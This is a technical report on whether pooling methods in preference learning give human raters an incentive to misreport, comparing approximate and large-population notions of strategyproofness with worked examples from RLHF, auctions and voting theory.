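# Approximate and large-population strategyproofness in preference learning

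## What does it mean for raters to be truthful when their preferences are pooled?

Preference learning trains an AI system on the judgements of people, called raters, about which of its outputs are better. Raters often disagree, so a developer has to combine their judgements into a single standard for the model. A rater who understands this may gain by reporting preferences other than their own, much as a voter may abandon a favourite who can't win to help defeat a candidate they like least. A method of combining reports is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Few useful methods meet this condition, so economists and computer scientists have studied weaker ones. Approximate strategyproofness allows a small gain from lying, and the large-population versions require only that the gain shrink towards zero as the number of raters grows.

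### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects human preferences between outputs and fits a reward model to them, which is a function that scores any output. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The rule by which the trained model chooses its outputs is called a policy. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds a step between collecting the preferences and fitting the reward model. When several raters judge the same output, someone has to decide how to combine their answers, and the raters' incentive to lie depends on that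 decision.

RLHF is now only one stage of training a language model. Lambert assigns it mostly style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, while a different kind of reinforcement learning handles tasks with checkable answers. Because judgments of style can't be checked this way, the developer has to rely on what raters report. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to do this rating. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's responses. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

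To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x) is the reward a rater attaches to output x, the rater prefers x to y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

If x and y have equal rewards, the model predicts that a rater will pick each half the time. If x's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance of picking x is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predicted choices, so only the differences between scores matter. A rater who picks x 88 times in 100 ends up with a wider gap between x and y than one who picks it 73 times. The model therefore treats more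 consistent choices as a stronger preference, and a rater can appear to care more by choosing more consistently.

### Utility and average welfare

Theoretical work usually assumes that rewards are linear. Each output has d features, numbers that might measure how detailed or how warm it is, and each rater has d weights. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Write θᵢ for the weights of rater i and φ(π) for the average features of the outputs that policy π produces. Rater i's utility from the policy is

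uᵢ(π) = θᵢ · φ(π)

and average welfare across k raters is

W(π) = (1/k) · [u₁(π) + … + uₖ(π)] = θ̄ · φ(π)

where θ̄ is the mean of the raters' weights. The last equality is what makes linearity so convenient. A developer who wants the highest average welfare can average the reported weights, treat the average as the pooled reward model, and choose the policy that scores best under it. That procedure is welfare-maximising pooling.

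Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that a developer can accommodate nonlinear preferences by adding features, though any guarantee is then only as good as those features. Averaging is perhaps more contestable, because it treats one person's unit of reward as equal to another's, even though each person's unit depends on how consistently they choose between responses.

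### What a truthful report is

Raters submit comparisons and never state their weights, so truthfulness has to be defined through their answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a truthful rater as one who answers each comparison at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by their true weights. A misreporting rater chooses different weights and answers as someone with those weights would. The definition does not let raters flip individual answers afterward, because that would conflate manipulation with correcting one's own mistakes.

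Given enough comparisons, the fit recovers whatever weights the rater chose to answer by, so we can treat raters as if they reported weights directly. A rater who lies this way gives the same answers as an honest rater with different preferences, so no one can detect the lie from the labels alone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if no rater can raise their expected utility by answering as if they had different weights, whatever data the others submit. Utility is always calculated with the rater's true weights. The condition is demanding because it must hold even when the others lie or answer nonsense, but it means a rater needs no beliefs about anyone else to decide whether to be truthful.

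The discussion so far assumes that raters should report their own preferences, but some are asked for something else. Under what Coyne calls the extension model, raters stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would. Under the evidence model, they report on some fact, which may be what their community finds acceptable. Under the authority model, they represent the public, and their preferences count in their own right. The contractors in Cox's report work from guides that describe an excellent response, which seems to fit the extension model. A developer can check such raters by including comparisons the designers have already answered, but there is no such check on raters who are asked for their own preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters represent the population the model should serve, which places their theory closer to the authority model. Incentives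 matter most under that model because the developer wants something only the rater knows.

### A lie that pays

A small example, adapted from one of their proofs, shows how a rater can gain. It has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Type 1 raters care only about detail and have weights (1, 0), while type 2 raters care only about warmth and have weights (0, 1). Reported weights must lie between −1 and 1. The developer can choose policy a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or policy b, which is more detailed but not warm at all, with features (3/4, 0).

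| Policy | Features | Utility of type 1 | Utility of type 2 | Average welfare, one rater of each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

If there is one rater of each type and both tell the truth, the mean weights are (1/2, 1/2). With these weights, policy a scores 1/2 and policy b scores 3/8, so the developer chooses a, and type 1 gets a utility of 1/2.

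If type 1 instead reports (1, −1), as if it disliked warmth, the mean weights become (1/2, 0). Policy a then scores 1/4 and policy b scores 3/8, so the developer chooses b. Type 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, type 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and true average welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

The cap determines how type 1 has to lie. Without it, type 1 could win by exaggeration alone, reporting any weight above 2 on detail and an honest 0 on warmth. With the cap, type 1 cannot exaggerate its weight on detail, which is already at the maximum of 1. It must instead feign a dislike of warmth, to which it is indifferent. If it reports a weight of 1 on detail, its reported weight on warmth has to fall below −1/2 before b overtakes a. An honest type 1 picks b over a in about 56% of comparisons, and one that answers as if its weights were (1, −1) does so in about 68%.

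Type 2's best response to a report of (1, −1) is to report (−1, 1). The two reports then cancel, so the mean weights are (0, 0) and the pooled reward model rates both policies equally. The outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule, and the developer has learned nothing about what either rater wants.

Raters can also gain by lying when the method doesn't average their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same policies and the same lie against MaxMin-RLHF, which chooses the policy under which the worst-off rater does best. With type 2's weights changed to (1/2, 1/2), type 1 again moves the choice from a to b and gains 1/4.

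### Raters with a stake, careless raters and saboteurs

The type 1 rater in the example lies because they will be better off under b. Many bad labels have other causes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and these problems call for different remedies.

Some disagreement between raters needs no remedy. Preference labels are judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable raters may differ, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. Types 1 and 2 differ in this way when both are honest.

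A careless rater has no stake in how the model behaves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors lost their jobs for letting an AI do their training work. Presumably they wanted to be paid for less effort and did not care how the model turned out. A strategyproof pooling rule would not fix this, because a rater who is indifferent between policies gains nothing from any report, true or false. Supervision and better-designed pay might help.

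A saboteur wants the outcome to be bad. Research on corrupted training data typically studies how well a method performs when an adversary has altered some fraction of the samples. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish that research from their own, which assumes a rater who pursues a reward and would report truthfully if doing so served that goal. If the saboteur is instead treated as a rater with true weights of (−1, −1), say, then the destructive report is the honest one, and a strategyproof rule gives the saboteur no reason to submit anything else. Strategyproofness also concerns a person who controls one report, whereas an outsider may submit labels under many names. Limiting what a rater can gain by lying therefore does not defend against sabotage, but limiting how far one report can shift the pooled reward or the chosen policy offers some defence, at least while the saboteur controls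 only a few reports.

The theory of strategic raters is about people like type 1. It is unclear how many contractors resemble type 1, since most of them follow someone else's guidelines. The theory fits better when a developer asks members of the public, or groups with opposed interests, how a model should behave.

### Why exact strategyproofness is too much to ask

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three alternatives can win and voters may hold any ranking, every such rule either always elects one fixed voter's favourite or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

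Assuming linear rewards does not by itself avoid the theorem. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each output its own feature, so that a rater's weights can express any ranking of the outputs. A strategyproof way of training on such raters would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so the theorem applies. If the method can use chance, a later theorem of Gibbard's shows that it must be a lottery over rules that each either follow one fixed rater or only ever choose between two fixed outputs. Such rules can greatly reduce average welfare.

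The theorem does not cover the running example, which has only two policies. No rater could gain by lying in a plain majority vote between a and b. Type 1's lie works because welfare-maximising pooling takes account of how strongly people feel, which they can easily fake.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when the model faces many separate questions with two possible answers each, linear preferences permit a wider family of strategyproof rules, including a separate vote on each question. Their main example is a lottery that picks a rater at random and follows that rater's preferences. They also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools labels without recording who gave them, becomes a rule in this family if three conditions hold. The model must meet the same mix of questions in use as in training, it must choose answers with the probabilities implied by the fitted scores, and each rater must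 always give the same answer to the same question. The result does not cover a model trained to give the top-scoring answer every time.

In the running example, the lottery is a fair coin flip. Type 1 gets b half the time, type 2 gets a the other half, and neither has any reason to lie. Average welfare is 7/16, compared with 1/2 under welfare-maximising pooling with honest reports. The loss is small here, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any such lottery can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the best attainable welfare, depending on the raters' preferences. Large losses arise when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite, because the lottery ignores the strength of preferences.

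A developer who wants to keep counting intensity therefore has to accept some incentive to lie, and it makes sense to measure it, as designers of machine-learned auctions already do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes how these designers train an auction to raise revenue while penalising regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting given what the others bid. In the example, type 1's regret is exactly 1/4, because lying secures b, the best available policy for type 1.

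## How do the three relaxed notions of strategyproofness differ?

Type 1's regret of 1/4 depends on what the other rater reports. If the other rater had also reported (1, 0), the developer would have chosen b anyway, and type 1 could not have gained by lying. So any standard weaker than exact strategyproofness has to specify how much a rater may gain and which reports from the others to consider. A standard for large pools also has to specify how large the pool must be.

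To compare the standards, let f be the pooling rule, which turns k reports into a policy. Rater i has true weights θᵢ and considers a false report θ′ᵢ, and θ₋ᵢ stands for the reports of the other k − 1 raters. The gain from lying is

gₖ(θᵢ, θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)) − uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ))

Both terms use the rater's true utility, and both are averages if the labels or the rule is random. Exact strategyproofness means gₖ ≤ 0 for all k, θᵢ, θ′ᵢ and θ₋ᵢ.

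### A fixed allowance

ε-incentive compatibility replaces the zero with a small positive number. A rule is ε-incentive-compatible for a pool of k raters if

gₖ(θᵢ, θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every θᵢ, every θ′ᵢ and every θ₋ᵢ

Kleine Buening and colleagues define the notion this way for RLHF and call it ε-strategyproofness. As in their definition of exact strategyproofness, the other raters may submit any data, and the gain is averaged over rater i's own random answers.

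This definition does not require a growing pool of raters, and ε can be small for other reasons. The bound for Kleine Buening and colleagues' method shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling the comparisons per rater therefore roughly halves the bound, but recruiting more raters does not lower it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under the conditions described earlier, ordinary RLHF gets exponentially close to a strategyproof rule as raters' answers become more consistent, if raters can misreport only which answer they prefer and not how strongly.

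Some guarantees resemble ε-incentive compatibility but cover less. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) satisfies "weak strategyproofness", which bounds what a group of raters can gain at one equilibrium, where every group misreports strategically. The bound does not cover what a group could gain by lying when the other raters are honest or careless.

### Allowances that vanish as the pool grows

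Liu and Pycia (2012), in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets*, study rules that assign things like school places by lottery. They fix the list of schools and let the number of people grow. They call a rule ε-strategyproof if lying never raises a person's chance of getting a given school, or one they like better, by more than ε, and asymptotically strategyproof if ε tends to zero as the number of people grows.

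This definition uses only rankings, but it translates into utilities. Expected utility equals the utility of the worst school plus a weighted sum of the chances of doing at least as well as each better school. The weights are the steps in utility from one school to the next, and they add up to the gap between the best school and the worst. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a lie that raises each chance by at most ε therefore raises expected utility by at most ε. In the notation used here, a rule is asymptotically strategyproof if

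for every ε > 0 there is a k₀ such that, for all k ≥ k₀, gₖ(θᵢ, θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every θᵢ, every θ′ᵢ and every θ₋ᵢ

This is still an ex post test, because it compares the truthful report with the lie given the other raters' actual reports, whatever they are, as if the rater had seen them.

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, replace it with an interim test, in which the rater has only a belief about the others. They assume that there are finitely many possible reports, so in preference learning the weights would have to come from a grid. A distribution m over reports has full support if every possible report has some chance of occurring. A rule is strategyproof in the large if

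for every ε > 0 and every full-support m there is a k₀ such that, for all k ≥ k₀, E[gₖ(θᵢ, θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)] ≤ ε for every θᵢ and every θ′ᵢ

where E averages over θ₋ᵢ, whose k − 1 reports are independent draws from m. Azevedo and Budish justify the change by what participants in a large market plausibly know. They may have a sense, perhaps a mistaken one, of how preferences are distributed, but they don't know exactly what everyone else has reported.

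The rater need not be certain of m either. If a rater thinks any of several distributions might be the right one, their expected gain is an average of the gains under each distribution. Each of those gains shrinks to zero, so the average does too.

Approximate Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility is weaker still, because truthful reporting only has to be nearly optimal against the distribution from which the others' preferences are actually drawn, which everyone is assumed to know. Formally, "every full-support m" becomes "the true distribution μ". A designer can meet this standard with a rule tailored to μ, but the guarantee no longer holds if the designer is wrong about μ or raters believe something else.

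| Standard | Pool size | Reports from the others | Permitted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | Every k | Every possible set | None |
| Asymptotically strategyproof | Every k above a threshold that depends on ε | Every possible set | Any ε > 0 |
| Strategyproof in the large | Every k above a threshold that depends on ε and m | Independent draws from m, for every full-support m | Any ε > 0, on average |
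| Approximately Bayes–Nash incentive-compatible | Every k above a threshold that depends on ε | Independent draws from the true distribution μ | Any ε > 0, on average |
| ε-incentive-compatible | The k at hand | Every possible set | One stated ε |

The first four rows are ordered from strongest to weakest. If no set of reports allows a gain above ε, the average gain over random sets can't exceed ε, so asymptotic strategyproofness implies strategyproofness in the large. Strategyproofness in the large implies the Bayes–Nash standard, provided μ has full support.

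ε-incentive compatibility does not fit into this order. An asymptotically strategyproof rule satisfies it for any ε you like once the pool is large enough, but may fail badly in a pool of ten. A rule that is ε-incentive-compatible at every pool size with ε fixed at 0.05 may go on offering a gain of 0.05 to raters in a pool of a million.

All the standards that permit a gain bound it for each agent separately and rely on agents being content with a nearly optimal report. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of large-market notions generally. The paper proposes a stronger property, uniform strategyproofness, under which truth is, with high probability in a large market, a dominant strategy for all agents at once.

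### Passing the interim test and failing the ex post one

The two tests can differ widely in a uniform-price auction, where a seller offers many identical units and every winner pays the same price. Suppose the price is the highest losing bid, or zero if no bid loses. There are k units and k bidders. One bidder values each of two units at 10, and each of the others bids 9 for a single unit.

If the first bidder honestly bids 10 for each of two units, there are k + 1 bids for k units. One of the bids of 9 loses and sets the price at 9, so the bidder pays 18 for two units worth 20, a surplus of 2. If the bidder instead asks for only one unit, there are k bids for k units, no bid loses and the price falls to zero. The bidder's surplus is then 10. Lying gains the bidder 8 for any number of bidders, so the auction is not asymptotically strategyproof. Azevedo and Budish note in a footnote that,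 however large the auction, someone can construct a knife-edge case in which one bidder changes the price substantially.

However, withdrawing a bid lowers the price substantially only if demand exceeds supply by exactly the amount withdrawn. In every other case, the bidder has to take the price as given, and an honest bid is best because it wins exactly the units worth more to the bidder than their price. If the other bids are independent draws from a full-support distribution, the probability that demand exceeds supply by exactly that amount tends to zero as k grows. The uniform-price auction is therefore strategyproof in the large.

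Azevedo and Budish compare this to tossing a fair coin many times. As the number of tosses grows, the effect of any single toss on the probability distribution of the number of heads vanishes. But if all the other tosses are fixed at an even split, the last toss decides whether heads has a majority.

The same auction shows why it matters that k₀ may depend on m. Suppose that, for any number of bidders, the first is almost certain that everyone else will bid 9 for one unit, but gives every other possible bid a tiny probability. That belief has full support, and if the probability is small enough, the expected gain from lying is still almost 8. If the belief stays fixed while k grows, more bidders depart from the pattern, and an exact match between supply and demand becomes unlikely. But no single pool size is large enough for all beliefs, so a developer who knows only that a pooling rule is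 strategyproof in the large can't work out how many raters to recruit.

Under welfare-maximising pooling, too, one rater can change the outcome in a large pool when two policies are nearly tied. With 2,001 type 1 raters and 1,001 type 2 raters, honest reports add up to the weights (2001, 1001), so of the two earlier policies, a scores 1,501 in total and b scores 1,500.75. If one type 1 rater reports (1, −1) instead, a's total drops to 1,500.5 and b wins. That rater gains 1/4, exactly as in the pool of two. The gain is the same with 201 and 101 raters, or with 20,001 and 10,001, so welfare-maximising pooling between these two policies is not asymptotically strategyproof.

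Some rules fail even the interim test. In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays their own bid. A bidder who values a unit at 10 and expects bids above 6 to win should bid a little over 6, however many other bidders there are. Azevedo and Budish's *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”* (2017) works through a similar problem with the Boston mechanism, which fills each school from the students who ranked it first before considering anyone's second choice. Suppose schools A and B each have places for a sixth of the students, and two thirds of students rank A first while one third rank B first. A student who ranks A first gets in with probability 1/4, and one who ranks B first gets in with probability 1/2. Both schools fill up in the first round, so nobody gets into their second choice. A student who values A at 1 and B at 0.8 therefore expects 0.25 from truthfully ranking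 A first and 0.40 from ranking B first instead. To work this out, the student needs to know only how popular the schools are, which parents can often find out.

Azevedo and Budish think the important distinction is between these two kinds of failure. They report that the rules with documented misreporting in large markets, including pay-as-bid auctions and the Boston mechanism, all fail to be strategyproof in the large. They also prove that any rule under which nobody prefers another participant's outcome is strategyproof in the large.

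### Another meaning of "asymptotically strategyproof"

Voting theorists also use "asymptotically strategyproof" in a different sense, for a rule whose share of manipulable profiles (complete sets of reports) goes to zero as the number of voters grows. This definition does not limit how much a voter can gain at the manipulable profiles that remain. Dey and Narahari (2013), in *Asymptotic collusion-proofness of voting rules*, trace this usage to Arkadii Slinko, who showed in 2002 that some common voting rules meet the definition when voters' rankings are independent and every ranking is equally likely.

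Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first-choice votes wins, shows the difference. Dey and Narahari count the possible vote totals at which a new voter would have no reason to lie. With three candidates, their bound implies that these make up at least 96% of all possible totals when there are 100 existing voters, and at least 99.96% when there are 10,000. The share of totals at which lying helps therefore approaches zero as the number of voters grows. But the largest possible gain from lying stays the same, because in the rare close race a voter who abandons a favourite with no chance of winning can still decide the election.

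Conversely, a rule can be manipulable at almost every profile and still be asymptotically strategyproof in Liu and Pycia's sense. Suppose a developer sets the length of a model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the average of the lengths that raters say they want, and each rater wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. In a pool averaging 0.5, a rater whose ideal is 0.8 does better by asking for 1, and nearly everyone else has a similar reason to exaggerate. But with k raters, nobody can move the average by more than 1/k, so nobody can gain more than that, and this bound approaches zero as k grows.

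The share of manipulable profiles also depends on how likely each profile is. A result that assumes equally likely rankings does not cover an electorate divided between two front-runners, where close races may be common. The voting theorists' notion resembles the Bayes–Nash standard in this respect. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a voter's expected gain from a given lie can't exceed the probability that the lie helps. A vanishing share therefore implies a vanishing expected gain, but only for voters who believe in the distribution used to calculate the share.

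Even when every ranking is equally likely, the share of manipulable profiles cannot shrink arbitrarily fast as the number of voters grows. *The Geometry of Manipulation* shows that for a deterministic rule that treats all candidates alike, with k voters and q ≥ 4 candidates, this share is at least 10⁻⁴δ²k⁻³q⁻³⁰, where δ is the share of profiles on which the rule would have to change to become a dictatorship. The bound is tiny in any real election, but for fixed q and δ it falls only in proportion to 1/k³.

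From here on, "asymptotically strategyproof" refers to the gain and never to the share of profiles.

### Why one relaxation is not enough

Strategyproofness in the large allows a rater a small gain from lying, and it also restricts which reports by other raters are considered when measuring that gain. At least for voting rules, either relaxation achieves surprisingly little by itself.

One relaxation lets a voter gain a small amount, at most ε, by lying, whatever the other voters report. Birrell and Pass (2011) note in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* that among deterministic rules with at least three possible winners, only dictatorships meet this condition, just as in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. This is because a ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. Suppose a lie changes the winner from y to x, and the voter prefers x. That voter might value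 x and everything above it at nearly 1, and y and everything below it at nearly 0, so the lie could gain nearly 1. Any ε below 1 therefore excludes every deterministic rule that exact strategyproofness excludes. Birrell and Pass avoid this result by using randomized rules, in which one vote can change each candidate's probability of winning only slightly.

The opposite relaxation allows no gain from lying, but tests this only against beliefs on which the other votes are independent draws from a single distribution. McLennan (2011), in *Manipulation in elections with uncertain preferences*, proved that the only acceptable rule is then the random dictatorship, the lottery over voters that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse. The theorem assumes that there are at least three alternatives, that the rule ignores voters' names, and that it never chooses an alternative when everyone prefers some other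 one. The result holds even though the relaxation seems large, given that a voter with such a belief has to average over all the ways in which a vote might matter.

The main step of McLennan's proof shows how flexible these beliefs are. Suppose two rankings put the same group of alternatives on top, in whatever order, and for some tally of the other votes, the group's total probability of winning depends on which of the two rankings a voter submits. McLennan picks a tally at an extreme corner of the set of tallies for which this happens, and constructs a distribution of votes that makes it overwhelmingly more likely than any other tally in the set. For tallies outside the set, both rankings give the group the same probability. A voter who has this belief and cares almost entirely about whether the winner comes from the group does strictly better with one of the two rankings, and will submit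 it even if the other is the honest one. A rule that is strategyproof in this sense therefore can't have this feature, and the theorem then follows from Gibbard's earlier results. The distributions in the construction have full support, so Azevedo and Budish's restriction to full-support beliefs would not avoid the theorem.

The theorem assumes that the rule ignores voters' names. A voter who regards the others as interchangeable considers every reshuffling of their votes equally likely, so under a rule that treats voters differently by name, the gain from a lie under one arrangement can cancel the loss under another. The assumption excludes such rules, which McLennan considers trivial because averaging them over all arrangements gives random dictatorship again. The theorem also holds when voters are unsure how many others will vote.

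Leung, Lui and Pass (2018), in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, show that the impossibility persists under a weaker efficiency condition. They weaken it because a rule that very occasionally elects a candidate whom everyone dislikes would still be reasonable. They require only that, for each candidate, there is at least one profile in which everyone ranks that candidate first and the rule elects that candidate with probability at least 1 − ε. Every candidate's probability of winning must then be within a constant multiple of ε of what random dictatorship would give. This bound does not grow with the number of voters, whereas adding error terms to McLennan's argument would have given a bound proportional to ε times the number of voters, which is useless in a large election.

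With both concessions, ordinary voting rules are allowed again. Suppose that a voter prefers c to a and a to b, with utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0, and believes that each of the others is equally likely to vote for a or b. Under plurality voting c has no chance, so the voter does best to vote for a instead of c. This lie helps only if a and b would otherwise tie. With 100 other voters and a coin toss to settle ties, the probability of a tie is about 8% and the lie gains about 0.02. With 10,000 others it gains about 0.002. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2014) uses this example and shows that the gain is at least of order 1/√k with k voters. Plurality therefore fails McLennan's test at every size, and it fails the ex post test because a tie is always possible. It is strategyproof in the large, because the chance that one vote matters shrinks to zero under any fixed full-support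 belief as the number of voters grows.

The permitted gain can't shrink too quickly, though. Leung and colleagues cite Gabriel Carroll's result that a version of McLennan's theorem still holds for deterministic rules if the gain shrinks faster than k^(−3/2). With 10,000 voters, k^(−3/2) is one in a million, far below the gain available under plurality in the example.

Restricting beliefs further can reduce the gain to exactly zero. Leung and colleagues suppose that the probabilities in voters' beliefs are multiples of some fixed fraction, and that their utilities are similarly coarse. Their rule elects any candidate who leads by a margin of roughly √k votes. If there is none, it eliminates everyone who trails the leader by more than that margin and recounts the ballots among the rest, repeating this until there is a clear winner or nobody is left to eliminate. In the example above, a and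 b would almost certainly finish within the margin of each other and c would be eliminated, so a voter who prefers c would lose nothing by voting for it. A further adjustment, which applies only with exponentially small probability, makes truthful voting exactly optimal. However, finer beliefs require a larger electorate, so it must be much larger for voters who distinguish between 50% and 50.01% support than for voters who think in steps of 10%.

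## What does strategyproofness in the large require when all raters get the same model?

Azevedo and Budish designed strategyproofness in the large for markets in which each person gets something of their own, such as units at an auction, a school place or a schedule of courses. Raters who train a single AI model all get the same model. This makes the standard so easy to meet that a rule can meet it while always choosing the policy that raters like least.

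### Why rules without envy pass

Azevedo and Budish's Theorem 1 is the earlier result that a rule is strategyproof in the large if nobody ever prefers another participant's outcome. Such rules are called envy-free. The theorem also shows that the expected gain from lying under them falls at about 1/√k in a pool of k participants. More exactly, for every full-support distribution m and every δ > 0, there is a constant C such that the expected gain from any lie is at most C · k^(−1/2 + δ). Quadrupling the pool therefore roughly halves the bound.

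The proof, in Azevedo and Budish's *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”* (2018), starts from anonymity. If a rule ignores names, what a person gets can depend only on their own report and on the tally, the share of the pool that submitted each possible report. A person who reports θ′ instead of the true θ joins the people who report θ′, who may receive something different, and also changes the tally slightly. Write m̂ for a tally, P(m̂ | θ) for its probability when the person reports θ, and u(θ, m̂) for the person's true utility from what someone who reports θ gets at that tally. The expected gain from the lie is then

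Σ P(m̂ | θ) · [u(θ′, m̂) − u(θ, m̂)] + Σ [P(m̂ | θ′) − P(m̂ | θ)] · u(θ′, m̂)

where both sums run over all tallies.

The first sum holds the tally fixed and measures how much better the person would do with what the θ′ group receives. This is the person's envy of the group, which can't be positive under an envy-free rule. The argument fails at tallies where nobody reports θ′, since there is then nobody to envy, but under a full-support belief the probability of such a tally falls exponentially as the pool grows.

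The second sum is what the person gains by making some tallies more likely and others less so. To bound it, Azevedo and Budish compare the probability of each tally under the two reports:

P(m̂ | θ′) / P(m̂ | θ) = [m̂(θ′) / m(θ′)] / [m̂(θ) / m(θ)]

Suppose there are only two possible reports, each equally likely, and 10,000 people. A typical tally might have 5,050 reports of θ′ and 4,950 of θ. The ratio is 1.02, so the lie makes this tally only 2% more likely. Lopsided tallies have larger ratios, but they hardly ever occur. If utilities are between 0 and 1, adding up over all tallies shows that the lie can raise expected utility by at most 0.008 by changing how likely each tally is. With 100 people, the limit is 0.08.

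Some rules do better than the theorem guarantees. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) studies a market in which people spend equal budgets of artificial money on shares of goods, at prices that balance supply and demand. The gain from lying in this market falls at least as fast as 1/k, because one person can move the prices only slightly. But no rate much faster than 1/√k holds for every envy-free rule. Plurality voting is envy-free because everyone gets the same winner, and the gain from lying was of order 1/√k in the earlier example of a close race.

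Theorem 1 also covers rules that ration by lottery, provided that after the draw nobody envies a person with a worse lottery number. In a large pool, the people who report θ and those who report θ′ get similar distributions of lottery numbers, so before the draw neither group has much reason to envy the other. The bound shrinks more slowly for these rules, at about k^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many people.

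### One model for everyone

The short derivation that extends this theorem to a shared model is original to this report. Suppose a pooling rule uses only the tally of reports to choose one policy for everyone from a fixed, finite menu. At any given tally, raters who report θ′ and θ get the same policy, so nobody can envy anyone and the first sum is exactly zero. The second sum tends to zero as before. Every anonymous pooling rule over a finite menu is therefore strategyproof in the large, and the gain from misreporting falls at about 1/√k or faster.

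This covers welfare-maximising pooling and MaxMin-RLHF, even though type 1 could gain 1/4 by lying under either rule in a pool of two. Azevedo and Budish note that their proof also works for an infinite menu of outcomes, as long as utility never exceeds 1 and an honest report never yields less than 0.

The derivation does rely on the theorem's other assumptions:

- **Anonymity.** Suppose a rule gives everyone the policy that rater 1 reports liking least. Rater 1 gains by lying in a pool of any size.
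- **Independent draws.** A rater who is certain that the others will split 2,000 to 1,001 between types 1 and 2 can still gain 1/4, as in the near-tie described earlier.
- **Finitely many reports.** Suppose the rule follows whoever reports the largest weights. On a finite grid, many raters in a large pool will report the maximum, so one more hardly matters. If there is no maximum, a single rater can outbid everyone.
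- **Bounded utility.** Without a ceiling, a tiny chance of changing the outcome could still be worth a lot. A finite menu and finitely many types provide the ceiling automatically.

The set of possible reports can be finite but still too large for the theorem to be useful in practice. A rater who answers 20 fixed comparisons can submit any of about a million sets of answers. If we treat each set as a possible report, most will never appear in a pool of 10,000 raters, and the actual tally will be far from the expected one. The constant C is then so large that the theorem gives no useful bound for a pool of that size. The true gain from misreporting may still be small, but showing this requires an argument about the particular pooling rule.

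Hellwig (2021), in *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences*, reaches a similar conclusion by assuming a population so large that each person has zero influence, which makes every anonymous rule strategyproof. Hellwig defends this as an idealisation of real populations, in which one person among a million has roughly a one in a thousand chance of affecting the outcome, which is the same 1/√k rate.

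### The lowest-welfare rule

When all raters get the same model, every anonymous rule is strategyproof in the large, so a developer can't use this standard to choose among them. For example, a rule that chooses the policy with the lowest average reported reward meets the standard, because it is anonymous and gives everyone the same policy. Yet under this rule, raters get the worst available policy if they all report honestly and the best if they all reverse the signs of their weights.

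In the running example with two policies, a rater has little incentive to lie. Suppose there are 3,001 raters, who may report only the weights of type 1 or those of type 2. The lowest-welfare rule then chooses b unless type 1 reports outnumber type 2 reports by more than two to one. A type 1 rater prefers b, so posing as type 2 never hurts and occasionally helps. If the rater believes that each of the others has a two-thirds chance of being type 1, the lie has about a 1.5% chance of changing the outcome. The rater gains 1/4 when the outcome changes, so the expected gain is about 0.004. Under any other fixed belief about the share of type 1 raters, the expected gain shrinks exponentially as the number of raters grows.

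Welfare-maximising pooling makes the opposite choice at every tally, so the same rater with the same belief expects to gain about 0.004 by telling the truth. Strategyproofness in the large does not capture this difference, because both amounts tend to zero as the number of raters grows.

Hellwig gives a comparable example from public finance, a rule that provides less of a public good when everyone wants more of it. This rule is strategyproof in the idealised population, but no exactly strategyproof rule for a finite population can behave even approximately like it. Hellwig therefore takes the example as a warning about the idealisation, and responds by requiring that no group of people can gain by misreporting together.

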